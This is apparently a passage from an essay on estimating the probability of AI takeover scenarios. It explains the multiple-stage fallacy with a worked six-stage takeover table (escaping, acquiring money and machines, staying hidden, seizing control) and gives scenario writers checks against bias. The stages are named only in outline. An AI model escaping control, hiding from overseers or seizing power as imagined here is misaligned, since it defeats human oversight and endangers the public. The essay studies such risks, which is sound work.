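The error about earlier stages is the least obvious, and an example shows how large it can be. Suppose a takeover has six stages, and nobody knows whether a certain AI is strong or weak. There is a 20% chance that it is strong. A strong AI has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The AI's chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is therefore (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 50%. But an AI that has already passed several stages is probably strong, so its chance of passing the next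 one is higher.

| Stage | Chance, taken alone | Chance, if the AI passed all earlier stages | Total so far, multiplying the 50%s | True total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It escapes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2. It gets money | 50% | 58% | 25% | 29% |
| 3. It gets machines | 50% | 68% | 13% | 20% |
| 4. It stays hidden | 50% | 77% | 6% | 15% |
| 5. People come to depend on it | 50% | 83% | 3% | 13% |
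| 6. It takes control | 50% | 87% | 1.6% | 11% |

Multiplying the 50% probabilities gives an answer about seven times too low. An AI that had passed the first four stages would have a 72% chance of passing the other two, close to the markets' odds for Trump at the same point.

The size of the error depends on how much the stages have in common. If the AI's strength made no difference and each stage were a coin toss, 1.6% would be correct. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an Alignment Forum entry, concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the outset, since many people were surprised. His mistake was more likely in what he implied about Trump's chances after Trump had already won four times.

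Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to. His most "egregious" example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that Yudkowsky had described a way to get predictions wrong, but said that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones went well, and had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see how well the method had worked for other people before anyone called it a fallacy.

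Readers of the post mostly took Kaufman's side. One thought the name blurred the difference between splitting a problem into stages, which is reasonable, and doing it badly. Another passed on a remark that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time. But a third explained how Kaufman could have gone wrong despite his care. His numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, in which case nearly all the later obstacles would be smaller too. There were some thirty probabilities to adjust in this way, and hardly anyone could properly imagine the world that each one assumes.

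*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, applies the complaint to AI takeover. It argues that people who multiply conditional probabilities get answers that are systematically too low, though its author was only 75% confident of being largely right. This is consistent with the evidence that details make stories seem too likely, because people probably overrate Clara's story when they judge it as a whole and underrate it when they split it into twenty pieces and give each one a cautious probability.

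People who expect disaster can misuse arithmetic in a similar way. Combining many middling probabilities with "or" raises the total about as reliably as combining them with "and" lowers it. If they list ten ways humanity could fail to prevent a takeover and give each an independent 20% chance, they get an 89% chance of at least one failure.

### Checks for authors

The two estimates that would help Anna and Ben, one for this route and one for any route, would also help Clara if she wrote them down before starting and made them again after finishing. If the numbers have gone up, she should be able to say what she learned that justifies the change, such as a fact about how power companies buy equipment, since a feeling that everything now fits together doesn't justify it.

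A scenario writer should also keep her discarded drafts. If she had to repair the plot nine times, she can use the list of repairs to see where an AI following this plan would need luck. The list is also more useful to critics than the finished story, where the weak points are hidden.

A scenario's author can estimate the probability of the whole chain by judging the story as a whole or by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. For the second method, before estimating each stage, she pictures a world in which all the earlier ones have happened and asks what else would probably be true there. If one method gives 40% and the other gives 2%, she needs to find the stage that accounts for the gap, because averaging the two numbers would only hide the problem.

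The author can then write an equally detailed story that ends well. Yudkowsky and Soares set this task for readers who aren't persuaded by the Sable scenario, but it is at least as useful to authors who find their own scenarios convincing. The *AI 2027* team did this by adding a "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises as the "race" ending. Hirt and Markman found in a third study that the effect of considering an alternative depends on how plausible people find it, so a token happy ending in which the AI turns out to be nice won't help much. The best time to sketch both endings may be before doing the research. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote out both possibilities before seeing any evidence resisted the bias as well as people who wrote the second one afterwards.

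For her happy story, Clara could keep the first four clauses and have the engineer's manager believe the engineer's report. The firm recalls one model of robot, and a power company that has read about the recall finds the same code in another. The police question the lawyer, who has kept every email, and the payments lead them to the rented computers. This story is no more likely than her first to come true in every detail, but it shows her that both endings depend on what happens to the engineer's report, which she had invented only to fill a gap in the plot.

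Once she has both stories, she should make the probabilities of all the possible endings add up to 100%, including a large share for endings she hasn't thought of. Otherwise she may end up believing more strongly in each story, as Tetlock's experts did.

She also shouldn't stop there, because she has two good stories but no evidence about the engineer. Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain a case of employee theft at a chain of burger restaurants. Those who wrote several explanations were more willing to wait and look for more information, but having several good explanations could make people feel they didn't need any more. Clara could find out how often companies act when an employee reports hidden code in a product, and how often they fire the employee.
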